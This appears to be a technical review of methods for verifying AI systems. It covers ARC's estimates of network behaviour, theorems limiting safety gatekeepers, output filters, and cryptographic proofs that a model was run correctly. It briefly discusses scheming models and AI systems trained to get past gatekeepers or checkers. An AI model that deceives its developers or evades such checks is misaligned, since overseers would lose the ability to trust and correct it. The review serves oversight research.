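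For neural networks, ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation. The two-unit network from earlier, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), illustrates the first step. Suppose each input independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The average of max(0, z) for such a curve is about 0.4 times its standard deviation, so each unit averages about 0.56 and y averages about 1.13. This calculation requires no sampling, whereas an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.12.

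In later layers, the totals no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method keeps a list of numbers called cumulants and updates it at each layer. Cumulants describe the units' averages, how the units vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation.

ARC's main published result is about networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers. It proves that the expected output can be estimated to a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem requires ε to be at most around 1/n, and it covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU.

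Their experiments did use ReLU, in networks with 256 units per layer. The best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code loses much of the advantage in running time. Extra width can make exact proofs much longer, but it makes these estimates more accurate because the errors of many unrelated units tend to cancel.

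The method also works for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output unit's total exceeds a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%, whereas 5,695 samples would usually not include the event. Alignment Research Center staff have launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve these algorithms.

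### What an estimate gives up

A compact proof is sound, so its bound holds for the network it covers, however unusual the weights are. ARC's method is guaranteed only on average over random weights, so its estimate for a particular network may be badly wrong without the calculation showing it. Training makes this more likely because it selects weights that work together, whereas the method assumes they are unrelated. Possibly for this reason, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, training was slightly less efficient than usual.

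The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve this by recording structure as it forms in the weights during training and giving it to the estimator as advice. Inspecting the finished network may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. In its post, ARC acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and adds that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

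Even a good method might explain the wrong things. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem for scheming, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance, but an explanation would still have to include it while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance. A participant who had returned to ARC replied that the organization had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

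The main reason to accept these losses is that the practical alternative for large networks is testing, which is also unsound and can miss rare failures that an estimate based on the weights might detect. Developers could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster that has never occurred in training, which ordinary training cannot do. If structureless errors have no short explanation, requiring proof may leave large models without a useful bound, however well people understand them.

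These advantages depend on the estimates being reliable for trained networks, but ARC has so far shown reliability only for random ones. ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

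## General limits on certifying alignment

A better method might need less computation than those described so far, but other limits apply to every possible method. These limits concern a universal checker, a program that could read the code of any AI system and always determine correctly whether the system is safe.

### A program that is safe only if a puzzle never ends

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The simplest rule forbids a single action, such as opening a safe.

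Take any computation that may or may not finish, and call it a puzzle. One puzzle goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, and nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. Now build this program from the puzzle:

run the puzzle; if it ends, open the safe.

Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something unsafe only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the search never ends, so a checker that could decide whether any program is safe would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists. If other computations replaced the search, the checker could determine whether any given computation ever ends. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936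 that no algorithm solves it.

To see why, suppose a program D solved it. We could then build a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. G loops forever if D's answer is "halts" and stops otherwise. When G receives its own code, it halts exactly when D's answer is that it doesn't, so D is wrong about G.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from one forbidden action to almost any property. If a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof uses the same construction. If a program that runs forever and produces nothing lacks the property, then some other program q has it. The program "run the puzzle; if it ends, behave like q" then has the property exactly when the puzzle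 ends. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, it is easy to decide whether the code contains an instruction to open the safe.

### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle also proves that no gatekeeper can eventually confirm every safe program without ever confirming an unsafe one, even if it can search for evidence indefinitely and need not reach a verdict on unsafe programs. If such a search existed, one could run it alongside the puzzle. Either the puzzle would end or the search would confirm that it never does, which would solve the halting problem.

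Violations of a prohibition are easier, because the gatekeeper can run an unsafe program until it opens the safe. Two other rules lack even this one-sided guarantee:

| Rule | Can a search confirm every violation? | Can a search confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every input | no | no |

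For the rule about secrets, suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs a puzzle and publishes a 0 when the puzzle ends. The program leaks the secret exactly when the puzzle never ends, because it then publishes nothing if the secret is 1. An observer would then see only that the program has not published anything yet. A program that runs a puzzle before answering anything breaks the rule about answers exactly when the puzzle never ends.

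Pérez-Acle also proves that the rules about visible behaviour that a search can confirm are those that a finite record of events can settle, whatever the program does later. One example is "publishes a signed statement before acting". Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to use this form where they can, but many of the things people want from an AI system take the form "never" or "always".

Any sound list of approval rules, however long, fails to certify some safe programs. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under the list and, if it finds one, opens the safe, which is forbidden. If the list certified this program, the program would find the certificate and become unsafe. A sound list therefore never certifies it, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe but has no certificate. Such a program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates.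 Pérez-Acle built programs of this kind against four simple checkers, and each was under 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

### Time limits and partial lists

Suppose a computer stops every program after T steps and the rule covers only those steps. A checker can then decide every case by running the program in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. It opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within the T steps, the verdict is wrong. So, provided that one program can run another efficiently, the checker must use at least a fixed fraction of the T steps to be right about this program.

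The program barely grows as T increases, because it only has to store the digits of T. A short program can therefore take an enormous amount of work to check. In an experiment with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran programs for the whole limit was always right about the program built to defeat it. A checker that ran them for half the limit was always wrong.

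Limited memory has a similar effect. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so it must repeat one within 2ᵐ steps, and from then on it does nothing new. That makes its safety decidable, but with just 300 bits the first repeat could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

A gatekeeper can avoid much of this work by admitting only some of the safe programs. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper which always reaches a verdict can meet its obligations exactly when there is a set A with

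O ⊆ A ⊆ P

for which an algorithm can decide membership. If O is the whole of P, no such set exists. But if the gatekeeper only has to admit programs that contain no instruction to open the safe, it can simply search their text. The eBPF verifier, which checks programs that extend an operating system's kernel, works on this principle. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

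Some rules reject more safe systems than others. Pérez-Acle applied the no-such-instruction rule to every possible machine of a very simple kind. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

### Random programs

The impossibility proofs use programs built to defeat a checker. To see how other programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. At every length, at least half of the unsafe programs performed the forbidden action within six steps.

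Short tests missed more violations in longer programs. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across programs of all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

For the rule about secrets, running the test for more than 64 steps did not reduce its errors. It still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that all of them came from programs that publish the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output is longer than the other whenever the test stops.

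Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". The experiment supports this for random instructions, but it leaves out programs whose true status was unknown, which may include the hardest ones. An AI system would not write programs at random if it was trying to get past a gatekeeper, or if its training had rewarded it for getting past one.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal applies limits like these to AI systems in general. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, argues that no verifier can have all three of these properties:

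- Soundness: it certifies a system only if the system's alignment score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a stated tolerance.
- Generality: it certifies every system that reaches this score, and its certificate covers every input in an unbounded domain.
- Tractability: it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

"Generality" thus combines completeness with a requirement about the domain. The paper gives three arguments, each of which assumes two of the properties and rules out the third. One valid argument is enough, because they all lead to the same conclusion, that no verifier has all three properties.

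If P ≠ NP, the argument from soundness and generality is valid, because a verifier with both properties would correctly decide every claim about every ReLU network, which is NP-hard, as discussed earlier. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking safety remains similarly hard when some error is allowed. Agarwal uses Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier, however slow, could have both properties for transformers that can run for an unlimited number of steps.

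The hardness argument for ReLU networks does not depend on an unbounded domain. The hard networks built from 3-SAT formulas need only inputs between 0 and 1, and Agarwal notes in the proof that the problem is NP-complete on bounded domains. Elsewhere in the paper, Agarwal claims that bounding the domain makes sound verification tractable, but the proof of that claim is for networks of a fixed size, for which "polynomial in the size" is no restriction. Verification can also be easy on an unbounded domain. For example, a one-line proof shows that the three-unit network at the start of this report has an output above −1 for all real inputs. Verifiers become fast by giving up completeness, as those that use interval bounds do.

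The argument that starts from soundness and tractability requires two systems, one aligned and one not, that give the same output on every input. Two systems with identical outputs are easy to make. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the network's internal description but none of its outputs. To show that such systems can differ in alignment, Agarwal cites four bodies of evidence, but three of them concern systems that match only on their training inputs.

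In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. They behaved like coin-seeking agents on the training inputs, but differently on inputs where the coin was elsewhere.

The fourth body of evidence does concern systems with identical outputs and different internal workings. Agarwal argues that these workings determine how a system behaves in new situations, but two systems that agree on every input also agree on new ones. They could still diverge if developers gave both the same further training. That would be a reason to include later training in the specification, whereas Agarwal's score applies to the system as it is now.

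Two of the theorem's conditions also contradict each other, so no definition of alignment satisfies both. One is that alignment depends only on the function a system computes, and the other is that alignment can differ between two systems that compute the same function.

The remaining argument starts from generality and tractability. It assumes that a fast verifier can examine only a finite sample of inputs and shows that a bad system could match a good one on that sample. The assumption holds for testing, but a verifier that reads the weights can quickly prove a claim about infinitely many inputs, as the three-unit network shows.

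The trilemma's conclusion therefore holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, but only the older complexity result supports it. Gumbau Mezquita's work, discussed next, cites a later version of the paper whose title refers to two impossibilities instead of three.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite their own code. An update rule Φ turns the code x of one version into the code Φ(x) of the next. The main theorem about such systems is that, for certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every x whether

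x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe.

The theorem requires Φ to turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never answers must count as unsafe, and Φ must turn it into another unsafe program. If two programs compute the same function, Φ must treat them alike. The theorem is correct by Rice's theorem, because whether x meets the displayed condition depends only on the function x computes, and some programs meet the condition while others don't.

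Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is known to be safe. This does not follow, and the paper's example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input. The update keeps the program's answer to input 0 and makes it run forever on all other inputs. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current version is safe, which the conclusion assumes is already known.

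The conclusion does hold for some update rules. Suppose the rule reads the current program's answer to input 0 as the description of a puzzle. On input n, the next version runs that puzzle for n steps. If the puzzle has ended by then, the next version runs forever. Otherwise, it answers 0. The next version is therefore safe exactly when the puzzle never ends, and knowing that the current version is safe does not help determine whether it will.

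Gumbau Mezquita also claims that a guarantee can last only once a system stops changing what it computes. A counterexample is a system whose first version answers 1 to every question, whose second answers 2, and so on. What it computes changes with every update, but the guarantee that it always answers still holds. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, though this limits self-improvement. A system could switch to a new version only after a checker has accepted a proof that the version is safe, but it would then miss safe updates for which it had no proof.

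Another theorem in the paper assumes that an adequate AI supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, and concludes that the supervisor's reliability cannot be certified either. A supervisor that only checks proofs doesn't need that generality and can be a small program, such as the checker that Desmartin and colleagues proved correct. A final theorem states that a system can evolve to fool any bounded checker indefinitely, but, like Agarwal's argument about samples, it covers only checkers that observe behaviour on a finite set of inputs.

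### Proving one system instead of all systems

A common reply to Rice's theorem is that developers need a proof about only one system, not a way to decide the safety of every possible program, and they can design that system so that a proof exists. Beckert and colleagues proved their sorting program correct even though it is written in a general-purpose language, in which most questions about arbitrary programs are undecidable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) infer from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But the lack of a method that works for all programs does not by itself make any particular program unpredictable.

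However, a proof system cannot prove the safety of some individual programs that are in fact safe. Gödel proved that a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in such a system and opens the safe only if it finds one. The program will never open the safe, because the system is consistent, but the system cannot prove this. Designers can avoid writing such programs.

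Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue for alignment by design, which means starting from components with a proved property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They also want every AI system to be guaranteed to halt. Ordinary neural networks already are, because each layer takes a fixed number of operations. If the input has L bits, one can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs, so its alignment is decidable, though usually not in any practical amount of time. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

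Knowing that programs always halt does not make their safety decidable unless input length is also limited. Consider a program that, on input n, runs a second program for n steps, then gives a forbidden answer if the second program has finished and a harmless one otherwise. The first program always halts, but it is safe on every input exactly when the second never finishes, which no algorithm can decide in general.

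Gumbau Mezquita argues that even this restriction fails, because a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite machine it might become. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, under which no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for all statements, but people may still be able to prove a particular statement for machines of every size.

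The more practical proposal from Melo and colleagues is to filter the network's output. A judge J(i, o) determines whether output o is acceptable for input i. If J rejects the network's output, the system returns a default output that J accepts. The final output is then always acceptable to J, whatever the network does, and the proof takes a few lines. The guarantee requires that J always halts and that it accepts at least one output for every input.

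The second condition can fail in control tasks. The car described earlier, 10 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second, has no acceptable action left. To prevent this, J would have to reject actions that lead to such states, which requires something like the safety certificate V. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining J, and no formal definition of J exists for human values.

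Loops can undo both guarantees. A language model stops when it produces an end-of-text token, but nothing ensures that it will, so developers set a maximum length. If an agent program calls the model repeatedly, the system may still run forever. Limiting the total number of calls restores halting, but J evaluates only one output at a time, and a series of individually acceptable actions can still do harm.

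### A language model with a bounded context

Suppose a language model accepts only prompts of exactly 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts. If its replies also have a maximum length and it always chooses the highest-scoring token, each prompt leads to one reply within a known number of steps. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to this model, and any specification that a program can check on a single reply is decidable.

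Testing every prompt is infeasible, as in the earlier example with 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps, about 10²⁴, as a limit for tractable computation. Even at one step per prompt, that many steps would cover all prompts of four tokens but not all prompts of five.

A proof would therefore have to use the structure of the network, and none of these theorems rules out a short proof about a particular model. Pérez-Acle's lower bound depends on a program that contains the checker and acts against its verdict, and there is no reason to expect this of an ordinary trained model. But the reply that developers can design a system to be provable is weaker for today's language models than for a sorting program, because developers choose a language model's architecture while training sets its weights, usually without regard to whether the result can be proved to have any property. Certified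 training does take this into account, but so far it has produced only small image classifiers.

A filter makes a proof about the model unnecessary if J can judge the replies. Judging becomes difficult again when the reply is a program, because the limit on the model's context does not limit how long the program runs, and the Goldbach program fits easily within 100 tokens. J is then in the same position as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper. It could accept only programs in a restricted language, or the computer could run each program in isolation and block any attempt at the forbidden action.

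## Proving to many machines that a model was run correctly

Customers of an online AI service send an input x and receive an output y, but they usually cannot tell which model produced y. A provider might substitute a smaller model because it costs less to run, or a model without safety training because it refuses fewer requests (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*). A proof of computation lets customers check that the advertised model produced y.

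### How the proof works

Most systems take four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that give the same code.
2. The provider runs the model on x and obtains y.
3. The provider computes a proof that the committed weights turn x into y.
4. Anyone who has the commitment, x, y and the proof can run a checking program, which accepts or rejects.

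A proof is succinct if its length and checking time grow more slowly than the computation it covers. It is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes such a system for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The system turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, with multiplications and additions expressed as statements about polynomials. The checker tests these statements at random points instead of going through the equations one by one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, and zkLLM draws its points from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so a false statement almost certainly fails the test.

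Functions such as the exponentials inside attention need another method. The system stores the function as a table of inputs and outputs, encodes each pair as one number, and proves that every pair the model used is in the table. Let S₁, S₂, … be the entries the model used, T₁, T₂, … the entries in the table, and mᵢ the number of times the model used Tᵢ. The proof shows that

Σ 1/(β + Sⱼ) = Σ mᵢ/(β + Tᵢ)

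for a random number β chosen by the checker. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the model used 4, 4 and 9. Both sides are then 2/(β + 4) + 1/(β + 9). If the provider had slipped in a 5, the left side would contain 1/(β + 5), which no choice of counts can reproduce, and the two sides would differ at nearly every β. The provider must commit to the entries and counts before learning β. Otherwise it could look for false entries that happen to fit.

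These equations use whole numbers, so the proof covers a rounded copy of the model. The rounding does little harm to the model's quality. For Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.036 to 7.049.

An accepted proof shows that the committed model gave this output for this input, not that the output is good. If the model's output is sampled at random, the provider can also run the model repeatedly and send the answer it likes best, unless the proof fixes the random numbers too.

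### Carrying a proved property to every machine

A commitment can link a proof of computation to a proof about behaviour. Suppose a laboratory proves that the network f with commitment c satisfies φ(x, f(x)) for every x in D, and publishes the result with c attached. Another machine later receives an output y and a proof that the network with commitment c produced y from x. If x is in D, then φ(x, y) holds. The laboratory does the computationally intensive work once, and every other machine only has to compare commitments, check that x is in D, and check the proof of computation.

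Linking the two proofs adds little for some specifications. If φ forbids the advice "clear of conflict" in a certain situation, a pilot can see whether the network gave that advice. The link is more useful when φ concerns several outputs at once. With local robustness, for example, a machine that receives a single label cannot determine from it whether the picture's neighbours would get the same label, but with both proofs it can verify that they would. The certificates for CROWN's bounds described earlier could supply the robustness proof without revealing the weights.

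The proof of the property and the proof of computation must cover the same function. The proof of computation covers a rounded copy of the network, so the laboratory has to prove the property for that copy, or prove it for the original network with a margin larger than any rounding error.

### The cost for n checking machines

Sun and colleagues measured their system on 12 cores of an AMD EPYC 7413 processor and one A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Each proof covers one pass of the model over a text of 2,048 tokens.

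| Model | Commit (once) | Prove | Check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 0.34 s | 141 kB |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 s | 221 s | 0.90 s | 147 kB |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 3.71 s | 160 kB |
| Llama-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
| Llama-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 3.95 s | 188 kB |

OPT-13B has about 100 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, but proving took only about ten times as long, and so did checking. The time doesn't grow exponentially because a proof of computation covers a single input and has no cases to split.

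A provider could generate a whole answer first and then prove one pass over the finished text, with an extra proof that the model's scores led to each token. The 803 seconds of proving time in the table already cover 2,048 tokens, and the provider commits to a model only once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats a much higher estimate, that a 2,000-token answer from Llama-2-13B would need about 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitments. That estimate multiplies both times in the table by 2,000, as if each token needed its own full proof and commitment.

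Now suppose n machines want to check the same answer. If a re-run takes C seconds, n re-runs take nC. If a proof takes P seconds to produce and V to check, the total is

P + nV.

When Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM on a computer with a Ryzen 9 9900X processor and an RTX 3090 graphics processor, a proof for Llama-2-7B took 388.3 seconds. They report 2.36 seconds per check, the same as in the table. Proving once and checking 1,000 times would therefore take 388.3 + 2,360, or about 2,750 seconds in total. With the A100's proving time, the total is 2,980 seconds. The provider also needs 531 seconds for the commitment, once per model.

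The formula holds only if every checker can accept the same proof. In zkLLM's protocol, the checker supplies the random numbers, and another checker has no reason to trust numbers it did not choose. The usual remedy is to derive the numbers from a hash, a short code computed from the provider's earlier messages that nobody can force to take a chosen value. Without this step, the provider must produce a new proof for each checker, and the total becomes n(P + V), or four and a half days for 1,000 checkers.

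Sharing one proof saves time only if C is greater than V. The break-even point is then

n = P/(C − V).

For a machine that needs 60 seconds to run the model, this is 6.7, so the proof takes less time when there are seven or more checkers. If C is less than V, the proof takes more time for every n, and the gap grows with each additional checker.

On a modern graphics processor, C is probably less than V. Llama-2-7B needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 29 trillion for 2,048 tokens. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a third of that speed, a run takes about 0.3 seconds, and 1,000 re-runs take about five minutes, compared with 46 minutes for the proof. The gap narrows for larger models, because the time to re-run a model grows in proportion to its number of parameters, while the checking time in the table grows roughly with the square root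 of that number. If both trends continued, the two times would be equal at several hundred billion parameters, far more than any model in the table has.

Unlike re-running the model, checking the proof does not require the weights, which the owner may want to keep secret and which take up about 14 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B. A checker needs only the 8-megabyte commitment and the 183-kilobyte proof.

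A recent commercial claim would change the comparison if it holds up. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable reported in August 2026 that it could prove runs of Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 graphics processor, with proofs that take 0.157 to 0.648 seconds to check. By the same rough estimate as before, re-running that model on a 16,000-token text would take an H100 about three seconds, so with enough checkers, proving the run once and checking the proof many times would take less total time than re-running the model for each checker. However, Attestable calls the results "alpha", has not named its proof system or published the total proving time, and rounds its matrix multiplications to whole numbers. As of 12 August, noze had found nothing public that would let outsiders repeat the measurements.

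### When every machine checks every other

The total checking time grows faster if each of the n machines also runs the model for itself and has to convince all the others, because this requires n(n − 1) checks. For 1,000 machines, that is 999,000 checks. At 2.36 seconds each, they take 27 days of computing in total, or 39 minutes per machine. Doubling the number of machines roughly quadruples the total.

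Combining proofs can reduce this. Suppose one proof is valid if a certain number a is zero, and another is valid if b is zero. Instead of testing both, a checker can test whether

a + rb = 0

for a random r. If either number is not zero, at most one value of r passes the test. Real systems merge whole proofs in a similar way. Merging 1,000 proofs in pairs takes 999 merges in ten rounds, after which each machine checks only the final result. The total is then 999 merges and 1,000 checks. How much time this saves depends on the cost of a merge. The machine that does the merging needs no special trust, since everyone checks its result. If the final check fails, the machines can find the culprit by following the failed half of each merge back to a single proof.

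*ZKTorch* (2025), a compiler that produces zero-knowledge proofs of a machine-learning model's run, uses this kind of merging, called accumulation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it takes about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. Merging reduces the number of checks, but every machine must still produce its own proof, so the proving time remains nP.

### One layer at a time

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) instead splits the proof into one per transformer layer. Each proof shows that the layer's output follows from its input and includes commitments to both. The checker confirms that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment, so the provider cannot combine layers from different runs. Several machines can prove different layers at the same time, and none needs enough memory for the whole model.

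Wang measured small models on one Intel Xeon processor with 64 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. A full transformer layer with a width of 128 took 94 seconds to prove. For the attention part alone, checking time rose from 13 milliseconds at width 16 to 3.4 seconds at width 256. zkLLM takes less time than that to check all of Llama-2-7B, whose layers are 4,096 wide, though on different hardware. For GPT-2, with 12 layers of width 768, Wang projects a total proof size of about 83 kilobytes and extrapolates a proving time of 14 minutes, or two minutes with 12 graphics processors. When Wang ran the proofs in parallel on the Xeon, they finished only 2.66 times as fast.

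To save time, a checker could check six randomly chosen layers out of twelve, but a provider that had altered a single layer would then go undetected half the time. Wang suggests checking the layers that affect the output most, but acknowledges that full soundness requires checking every layer. A provider that knew which layers the checker would choose could cheat in the others.

### Checking one path through the network

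The protocol by Anchuri and colleagues is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. While the model runs, the provider records the output of every unit and commits to the record with a Merkle tree, which hashes the values in groups, then hashes the hashes, until a single hash remains. Changing any value in the record would change that final hash. The provider can later reveal any part of the record, along with a short list of hashes that proves the part belongs to it.

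The checker picks a random unit in the output layer. It requests that unit's value, the values of all the units that feed into it and the weights in between, then recalculates the unit's value. It then picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated units all over the network works less well. When Anchuri and colleagues compared similar models, the differences appeared mainly in the late layers, so a check of an early unit would probably pass.

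On the computer with the RTX 3090, committing to the record for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.44 milliseconds. The provider sends about 3.4 megabytes, nearly 20 times as much as a zkLLM proof. The recorded arrays have 64 rows, which suggests a text of 64 tokens instead of zkLLM's 2,048, so the workloads may differ. But text length alone can't explain a difference between minutes and milliseconds.

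The formal guarantee covers a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's true record. The researchers tested this with two versions of Llama-2-7B, one with chat training and one without. The measured difference between them rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, enough to tell the versions apart. The researchers also tried to forge records with an optimisation method, but failed in every one of about 3.5 million path checks.

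A provider that can submit any record is harder to catch. If it changes only a few units in a layer of N units, checking a single path may have only a 1/N chance of detecting the change. With N = 4,096, a checker would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of detection. At 3.4 megabytes per path, that is more than 40 gigabytes, three times the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues leave a full guarantee for language models as an open problem.

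The protocol also reveals some weights and internal values at each check. Each checker has to choose its own path, because making the protocol secure without interaction is another open problem. For 1,000 machines this adds little work, since their checks take about 12 seconds in total.

Another protocol in the same paper uses two providers, at least one of which is honest. If they disagree, the checker searches for the first step at which their records differ, halving the range each time. With 192 recorded arrays, this takes at most eight rounds, and the checker then recalculates only that step.

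### Re-running a model that never repeats itself exactly

A verifier who re-runs a model cannot require identical text without wrongly accusing honest providers, because two honest runs often give different answers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

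Their method compares the runs statistically. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software typically adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same starting number for their random-number generators, they add the same noise, and only rounding can make their choices differ. For each token, the checker calculates

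(highest total) − (total of the provider's token),

which is zero when the two agree. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than in honest runs.

With 300 tokens, this method distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. If the provider also sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, two tokens are enough. But the fingerprints alone don't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any text, run the model on it and send matching fingerprints.

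Each checker needs the weights and must re-run the model, so n checkers still need nC in total, where C is the time for one check. C is less than the time the provider needed because a checker can process all the tokens of a finished answer together, which is typically three to five times as efficient as generating them one by one. The guarantee is statistical and is strongest against changes that affect every answer. Small changes are harder to detect when the checker and the provider use different graphics processors. For one model, the method then could not reliably detect a 10% increase in the randomness setting.

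### How many answers to audit

A provider that gives millions of answers does not have to prove each one. If a fraction q of the answers is false and an auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 1% and k = 300, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. It is nearly the same whether the provider gave a hundred thousand answers or a billion. With zkLLM on the RTX 3090, 300 proofs for Llama-2-7B would take about 32 hours, while a million would take 12 years. A hundred machines could share the audit by checking three answers each, if they report their findings to one another.

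The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could use the right model only for those. The check must also be reliable. If it detects a false answer only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qd)ᵏ. In the worst case of the path protocol, where d is 1/4,096, 300 audits would have only a 0.07% chance of finding a false answer.

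Random audits can catch a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but they offer little protection against one that switches models for a single important request. If one answer in a million is false, 300 audits have a 0.03% chance of finding a false answer.

### Proofs about training

An auditor may also want evidence of how good the committed model is. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average error on a set of texts or its score on a refusal test. The trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor selects the test data only after that. The trainer proves the committed model's score on that data without revealing the weights.

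Because of this order, the trainer cannot tune the model to the particular questions, but can still prepare it for that type of question. The proof shows that the reported score is genuine, but the score is evidence from a sample, not a guarantee for every x in D.

Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, so these figures are not timings of a complete audit.

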